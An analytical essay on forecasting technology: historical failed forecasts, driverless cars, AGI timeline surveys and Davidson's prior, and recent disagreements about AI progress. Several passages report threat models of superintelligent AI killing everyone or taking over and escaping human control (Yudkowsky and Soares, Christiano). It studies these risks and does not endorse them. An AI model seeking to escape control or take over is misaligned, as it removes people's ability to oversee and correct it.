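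A settlement on the Moon lacked lasting demand. The United States landed twelve people there between 1969 and 1972, and in 1969 a government group proposed a lunar base. But the country had funded the landings to win a race with the Soviet Union, which it had just done. NASA's share of federal spending had already fallen from its 1966 peak of about 4.4%. President Kennedy had told NASA's head in 1962 that he was "not that interested in space", but the public did not hear the recording until 2001. An outsider could have suspected that support would fade, but could not have been sure.

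Henry Ford predicted in 1940 that a combination of aeroplane and car was coming. The engineer Moulton Taylor flew one in 1949, and US regulators approved it in 1956, but he built only six. By the late 1950s, the lack of orders had made the drawbacks plain. A vehicle that has to be safe on roads and in the air costs more than a car, does both jobs worse than a separate car and plane, and requires a pilot's licence. People could already buy a car and an airline ticket instead.

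Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Nuclear power stations soon opened, but he was wrong about the price. Simple arithmetic could have revealed part of the error. If fuel makes up 40% of an electricity bill, free fuel cuts the bill by only 40%, because customers still pay for the power station and the wires. C. Guy Suits, head of research at General Electric, had warned in 1951 that atomic power would be expensive. It was harder to foresee that reactors would become more expensive as companies built more of them.

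| Forecast | What happened | Condition it lacked | Could people have known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | Experiments but no power station | Low cost, many routes | Partly |
| Mass supersonic travel | Concorde, 14 in service | Low cost, public acceptance | Yes, by 1964 |
| Moon settlement | Six brief landings | Lasting demand | Suspected, not known |
| Flying cars | A few working models | Low cost, demand | Yes, by the late 1950s |
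| Very cheap nuclear electricity | Nuclear electricity at ordinary or high prices | Low cost | Mostly |

All five forecasts described physically possible technologies, so physical possibility alone is a poor guide to what people will use. Cost is the condition that appears most often, but also the easiest to misjudge. A forecaster who ruled out expensive technologies in the late 1950s would have missed solar panels. High cost is stronger evidence against wide use when each unit is a huge, custom-built project, as with reactors, than when factories can make millions of copies and improve the design over time.

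These cases illustrate the conditions but don't test them well, because anyone choosing conditions today already knows which technologies failed. "Strong demand" is also vague enough to fit almost any outcome. In a fairer test, judges would rate old forecasts using only documents from the time, without being told what had happened.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars met most of the conditions early. People drive with two eyes and a brain, so the task is possible. Demand is obvious, and many companies have worked on it with different sensors and software. In 1940 the American designer Norman Bel Geddes predicted that the cars of 1960 would correct their drivers' mistakes. He expected highways to help guide the cars, but engineers eventually put nearly all the intelligence in the cars themselves.

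In 1995 a computer steered a minivan for about 98% of a trip across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. By the mid-2010s several companies were promising driverless cars by about 2020. In *Driving across the uncanny valley*, the blogger John Q (2020) admitted that his optimistic predictions had failed, and blamed delays that followed a few widely reported deaths. Fortune (2017) had predicted that "societal friction" would soon matter more than technology and would delay full autonomy by at least a decade.

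That forecast looks accurate about the timing but less so about the cause. Engineers also found the last part of the task much harder than the rest. According to Prospect, driverless cars took longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Brooks shared this concern about rare cases and was more pessimistic than most of the industry.

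Rare cases also make progress slow to measure. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the roughly 20 years of development at Waymo, Google's sister company, with the three hours AlphaZero needed to become better at chess than any person. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, while Waymo had to check each stage on real roads. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so 270 million miles of ordinary driving would include only about three deaths. A company therefore needs a very large fleet before it can show that its cars prevent deaths.

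Waymo began offering driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in October 2020. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). The company calculated that across 270 million miles its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But on 11 November California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide.

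A forecaster in 2015 who expected driverless taxis eventually, but gave no date, was right, while anyone who relied on having one by 2020 would still be without one in most places. The technical and regulatory obstacles are hard to separate, because the cars' trouble with an unusual situation led the regulator to act.

### Easy calls and hard calls

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that an outcome can be predictable even when the path to it is not. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes their example of an ice cube in a glass of hot water. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will go, but almost every possible path ends with a melted cube. Similarly, nobody can predict the winning lottery numbers, but a person who buys one ticket will almost certainly lose. They call such predictions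 "easy calls" and think good forecasting consists of finding them.

They argue that one kind of easy call is predicting that somebody will eventually do something that physics seems to allow. Predicting when is hard. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, but could not have added that the first would be ready in six years. In October 1903, about ten weeks before the Wrights flew, the *New York Times* suggested that a flying machine might take one to ten million years.

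The failed forecasts fit the rule about physics better than one might expect. People did build a supersonic airliner, a flying car and a nuclear power station, and landed on the Moon. The forecasters were wrong to expect that these things would become common or cheap. The rule is also safe partly because "eventually" has no deadline, so no delay can prove it wrong.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any person at almost every mental task. They think it is easy to predict that machines will surpass human minds, and also that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the chess program Stockfish to show that an outcome can be predictable even when the steps toward it are not. A person playing against Stockfish can't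 predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

The chess example works because everyone knows what Stockfish is built to achieve. For a superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue that nearly all the goals it might acquire in training would end badly for people. Physicists can calculate what share of an ice cube's possible paths leads to melting, but nobody can do the same for the goals of an AI that does not exist. Quirk accepts that machines will surpass people and could defeat them, but is less persuaded that they would choose to. He also objects that the physics analogy implies as much certainty as a natural law. He still thinks nobody should build superintelligence, because even a 10% chance of extinction is too high.

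### From capability to everyday effects

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) doubt that capability is the right endpoint to forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI affects society only when people turn new methods into useful products and those products spread through the economy, and that the speed of each stage is limited. Their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains what slows each stage.

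| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | A code editor with AI | Making a capable model reliable and useful |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Learning and changing habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Reorganising companies and changing laws |

Narayanan compares AI with the electrification of factories. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not supply more than half until around 1920. Owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. They gained much more when they later rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Other inventions took as long. In 1935 the American sociologist S. C. Gilfillan estimated that major inventions had taken an average of 24 years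 to get from a first working machine or patent to practical use, another 14 to succeed commercially and 12 more to become important.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that fast progress in the laboratory is no reason to expect equally fast change outside it. In September 2025 they reported that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users tried its "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also notes that Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for 2026 were strikingly accurate about the technology, but his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

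Some of this evidence is out of date. AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than most forecasters expected, so customers have adopted AI faster than the early usage figures suggested. Revenue is a weaker measure of how far companies have adapted to AI, because a company can pay for it long before reorganising its work. The comparison with factories may also overstate the delay for AI that needs no new buildings or machinery, though hospitals and courts would still have to change their rules.

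Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all four stages for ordinary products, because their argument requires only one superintelligence that acts without waiting for companies to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on an AI's power come from institutions and the physical world, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, and that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself repeatedly, though in 2025 they thought researchers were nowhere close to that.

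## What can be forecast about AI by 2100

AI already meets several of the conditions that make a technology foreseeable without a date. Physics allows machine intelligence, customers pay heavily for AI, and many groups are working on it. A forecast that gives AI until 2100 is therefore more likely to be right than one that names a year. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for such a forecast in April and May 2026, in the eighth survey of its LEAP panel. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

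- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The first criterion refers to how well people performed in 2025, so the standard won't rise if AI makes people better at their jobs. It is still demanding, because AI would fail it by falling short in a single occupation. (A footnote in the institute's post describes AGI differently, as beating the best human performance on the "vast majority" of non-physical tasks, with no limit on cost.)

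LEAP counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panelists agree that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The years apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, so the overall chances are lower:

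| By | Experts' chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Rough overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years after the date in the institute's summary.

The last column is only approximate, because the product of two group medians can differ from the median of the panelists' individual products. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 50%, 30% and 80% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The median answers are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives 25%, 24% and 76%, with a median of 25%.

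Settling a forecast by vote also caused trouble in an earlier survey. In 2025 the institute asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and first reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected that someone could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose that answer, so the figure was not a probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected its wording, and in 2026 it avoided the mistake by asking for the probability of a majority. The result still depends on the panel's opinion, and someone who is sure that AGI will exist might expect the panel to keep arguing about it. The institute has planned surveys only through 2028, so a vote in the 2050s would need a new panel.

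### How a distant deadline absorbs disagreement

Forecasters who disagree about 2050 often give similar chances for 2100. In 2022 the same institute ran a four-month tournament in which teams of superforecasters and experts tried to persuade each other. One question was when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The table gives the results, which Hadshar wrote up with the institute, and three other forecasts.

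| Forecast | Made in | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model (enough computing is affordable) | 2020 | 46% | 78% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts in the tournament | 2022 | 45.5% | 85% |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting group | 2023 | 63% | 81% |
| LEAP experts | 2026 | about 40% | 80% |

The highest figure for 2050 is three times the lowest, but all five figures for 2100 lie between about 75% and 85%. The tournament samples were small, with about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts answering this question.

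In the simple waiting-time model, people who disagree about when AGI will arrive disagree slightly less about whether it will arrive by 2100. Suppose one person expects an average wait of 20 years from the end of 2026 and another expects 40. The first gives AGI a 39% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 98% chance by 2100, while the second gives it 22% and 84%. Both chances are high for 2100 because AGI could arrive decades later than either person expects and still meet that deadline.

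A late deadline does much less to settle disagreements about definitions. After the tournament, the institute asked about cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that changes the world as much. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, less than they had given Bostrom's announcement by 2050. More people answered the second survey, which may explain some of the difference, but the stricter wording probably explains more.

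Agreement about 2100 doesn't prove the forecasts are accurate either, because the forecasters may share the same errors. Todd found that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI over 18 months. LEAP's panelists also answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem and before METR reported the speed-up at Anthropic. Their 80% may therefore be too low, though forecasters who recently underestimated AI's test scores could still be too confident in a forecast that covers every office job.

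### Davidson's estimate from years of failure

One older estimate for 2100, from *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), is far below the rest. Davidson asked what a person could reasonably conclude from knowing only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had built AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, for no more money.

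Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a model that starts from a rule proposed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The model treats each year as a new attempt with the same unknown chance of success. If n attempts have all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a chance of 1/(n + 2). AI researchers had tried for 64 years, from 1956 to 2020, so the chance for the following year was 1/66. The chance of success within the 16 years to 2036 was about 20%.

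Davidson thought this was much too high, because the same rule gives AGI a 50% chance in the very first year of research. He replaced that with a first-year chance of 1/X, where X is a number the forecaster chooses. In the version he favoured, this gives

chance of AGI in the next m years = m / (X + n + m − 1)

With X = 2, the formula is Laplace's rule. To choose a better X, Davidson considered how often serious scientific fields achieve their most ambitious goals and how often a technology transforms work. He settled on a range from 100 to 1,000, with 300 in the middle. The last column of the table extends the formula to 2100.

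| First-year chance | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 55% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 33% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 18% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 7% |

Calendar years are a poor measure of effort when a field is growing, so Davidson also counted attempts by the growth in researchers' total working time and in the computing used for the largest AI systems. His middle estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% using calendar years, 8% using researchers' time and 15% using computing. For his final forecast, he relied on intuition to give each measure a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible a weight of 10%. This gave a chance of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, though other inputs he found plausible put the 2100 figure anywhere from 5% to 35%.

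The method's weakness is that it counts the years without AGI but ignores progress toward it. At the end of 2026, the version with X = 300 and calendar years gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2100, slightly less than in 2020, because six more years have passed without it. During those years AI went from struggling with school arithmetic to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. Davidson meant his estimate as a starting point, to be revised with other evidence. Karnofsky considered it along with expert surveys and Cotra's model, and put the chance by 2100 at about two in three.

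Davidson's calculation is still a good answer to people who dismiss AGI because researchers have been promising it since the 1950s. If the yearly chance of AGI starts at 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. The method gives a very low forecast only if one would have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries.

### What forecasters expected in November 2026

By late 2026 the argument among people who study AI closely was mostly about the next few years.

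| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can do all white-collar work, before 2028 | 35–65% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | over 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence within a year | about 1 in 3 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | AI better than any human expert, before 2029 | about 20% |
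| Ege Erdil | Full automation | median 2040 |

The forecasts by Lifland and colleagues and by Christiano assume that developers don't deliberately slow down.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo said AI was slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up greatly after that, and thinks automated researchers would quickly fix AI's present weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn the same thing.

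Erdil, who works at Google DeepMind, told Patel that an intelligence explosion depends on a feedback loop nobody has shown to be strong enough. AI researchers would have to keep finding better methods with a roughly fixed supply of computing power and real-world data, and each improvement would have to lead to enough further improvement to sustain the process. He thinks the evidence justifies only a 10–20% chance of such an explosion within three years. His timeline has changed since a 2025 interview with Patel, in which he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu put AGI about three decades away.

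Early in 2026, Patel would also have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he explains that progress in mathematics changed his mind. AI had solved famous problems without showing that it could ask deep questions or invent new theories. This gap matters to mathematicians because their goal is understanding, but AI companies mostly care whether a new method measurably improves a model. Patel concludes that persistence and wide knowledge of other people's ideas will matter even more in AI research than they did in mathematics.

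*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers two good objections from readers. One reader, who uses AI every day at work, saw no sign of such abilities. Patel agrees that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, including editing his videos, but expects narrow skill at AI research to produce models with broader skills. Another reader, Cindy Wu, argued that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't cheat. Patel replies that good measures exist, such as a model's error on text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game measure is more convincing, because a model's error on text does not show how well it will do a job.

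In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that faster research will change what models fundamentally are. He expects AI to surpass people within a few years at the engineering needed to run large experiments. He thinks industry researchers see this acceleration and wrongly conclude that AI will soon be better than them at their whole job. He expects good ideas to become scarcer than good engineering.

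Kokotajlo, Christiano, Patel and Erdil therefore disagree about the next decade or so. None of these forecasts is for 2100, but even Erdil's median date is sixty years before then. If full automation had a median wait of 14 years, and the same chance of arriving in each year until it did, the probability of it arriving by 2100 would be about 97%. Lambert's view could lead to a disagreement about 2100, but only if researchers also fail to find the missing ideas this century.

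Some critics reject the question itself because they think AGI is not a coherent threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and revised by researchers, describes their argument that AI can be expert at programming and poor at simple physical reasoning. A system that beats people in 80% of fields might be close to AGI or very far from it. This objection does not defeat LEAP's definition, which requires AI to be good at every non-physical occupation. But anyone who thinks AI's abilities will stay uneven has a reason to give AGI less than an 80% chance of arriving by 2100.

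### What could keep AGI from arriving by 2100

Present methods may lack something essential. Several teams in the 2022 tournament cited experts who thought deep learning, the approach behind all of today's leading models, would never reach AGI without another breakthrough. Whether that would matter by 2100 depends on how hard the breakthrough is to find:

| Yearly chance of finding it | Chance it is still missing in 2100 |
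|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 2% | 22% |
| 1% | 48% |

This obstacle alone could explain LEAP's 20% chance of no AGI only if a necessary discovery were certainly missing and had just a 2% or so chance of being made each year. That is possible, but the yearly chance should be higher when many well-funded groups are looking for it with AI's help.

Shortages of computing power or electricity seem more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040. Three more doublings after that would take nearly the whole present supply, so for much of the century developers would have to rely on more efficient chips and methods rather than more power. If efficiency doubled only every five years, it would still improve about 4,000-fold between 2040 and 2100. Chips may stop improving well before then, but the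 human brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little power.

A war, a pandemic or an economic collapse could also stop AI research, though one tournament team pointed out that war might speed it up if countries raced to build better weapons. A ten-year interruption would lower LEAP's implied chance of AGI by 2050 from 40% to about 22%, but the chance of AGI by 2100 would fall only from 80% to about 74%. To prevent AGI this century, a catastrophe would have to destroy the chip industry and keep anyone from rebuilding it for decades. If the catastrophe were an AI takeover, AGI would probably have arrived first.

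The last obstacle is a deliberate halt. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI in the United States and pause advanced AI development, Reason magazine reported. The bill has not become law, and a national ban would leave other countries free to continue. A halt lasting until 2100 would need agreement among all the countries able to train advanced models, and successive governments would have to renew it. If such an agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a one-in-ten chance of lasting 74 years. Countries have kept their bans on human cloning for decades, but there is much less demand for cloning people than for cheap expert work.

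A halt differs from the other obstacles because people can choose it. Climate scientists give separate forecasts for high and low emissions so that a government deciding whether to cut emissions can see what each choice would lead to. AI forecasters could likewise give one probability if development continues and another if countries stop it. LEAP's 80% combines the two, so a government cannot use it to judge what a ban would achieve.

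Forecasts can also influence the choice. Sarma and colleagues cite Gordon Moore, who said his forecast for computer chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company feared falling behind it. A widely believed forecast of AGI in 2027 could bring the date forward by attracting more investment, or delay it by frightening governments into a ban.

### What the forecast leaves open

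If AGI arrives by 2100, its economic effects could still be small or enormous. LEAP's definition allows AI to cost five times as much as a worker, and at that price few employers would use it for ordinary jobs. If it cost a hundredth as much as a worker, it could greatly change office wages. The tournament's forecasters disagreed far more about these effects than about whether AGI would arrive. The median expert gave a 19% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.75%.

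LEAP's panelists are similarly unsure how important AI will become. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would match a "technology of the century" such as electricity, 24% that it would match a technology of the millennium, 11% that it would rival the rise of humans, and 30% that its impact would be smaller than any of these. These forecasts don't set an upper limit on how capable AI could become after it surpasses people.

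They also don't show who would benefit. About 58% of LEAP's experts expected AI to be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. The experts may understand the technology better, but many also have safer jobs than the people who disagree with them.

It is also unclear whether people would stay in control. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave an interview as a private citizen in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10% than 1%. He thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under human control. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. Kokotajlo and Erdil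 disagree about how well powerful AI would treat people and how much the good behaviour of current models shows, and their disagreement would matter just as much if they both expected AGI in 2060.

### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for a range of futures instead of trying to predict when AGI will arrive. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which military planners prepare for without agreeing on how likely it is.

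The most useful forecast for anyone preparing for AGI is the chance that it arrives before they finish. By LEAP's rough figures, that chance is 20% for a reform that starts now and takes until 2039. For someone who is 25 in 2026 and hopes to retire around 2065, the chance of seeing AGI before retirement is about 60%, so a sensible pension has to work whether or not AGI arrives by then.

Whether to take a precaution also depends on its cost and the loss it would prevent. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $20 billion, it is worth taking if the chance of needing it is above 5%. Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% are both well above that, and the two agreed that the world needs a serious plan. Their disagreement matters for more expensive measures. A pause that cost a third of the loss it would prevent would be worth it at 50% but not at 20%. Erdil does think it is too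 early to pause, while Kokotajlo wants companies to slow down substantially.

Sarma and colleagues think governments can wait to adjust training and unemployment support until they see AI displacing workers. Waiting is reasonable if the change is gradual, but it would fail if companies automated most office work within a year or two. Security measures have to come earlier, because a stolen model cannot be taken back. Christiano wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

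Sarma and colleagues also recommend choosing in advance which observations would force a change of plan. One of their examples is AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks. If METR's latest trend continues, the 50% time horizon of public models will reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, around May 2027.

Another of their triggers is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its Claude models led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The two measures are not identical, but a government that checked this figure only each February would not have seen the rise until the following year.
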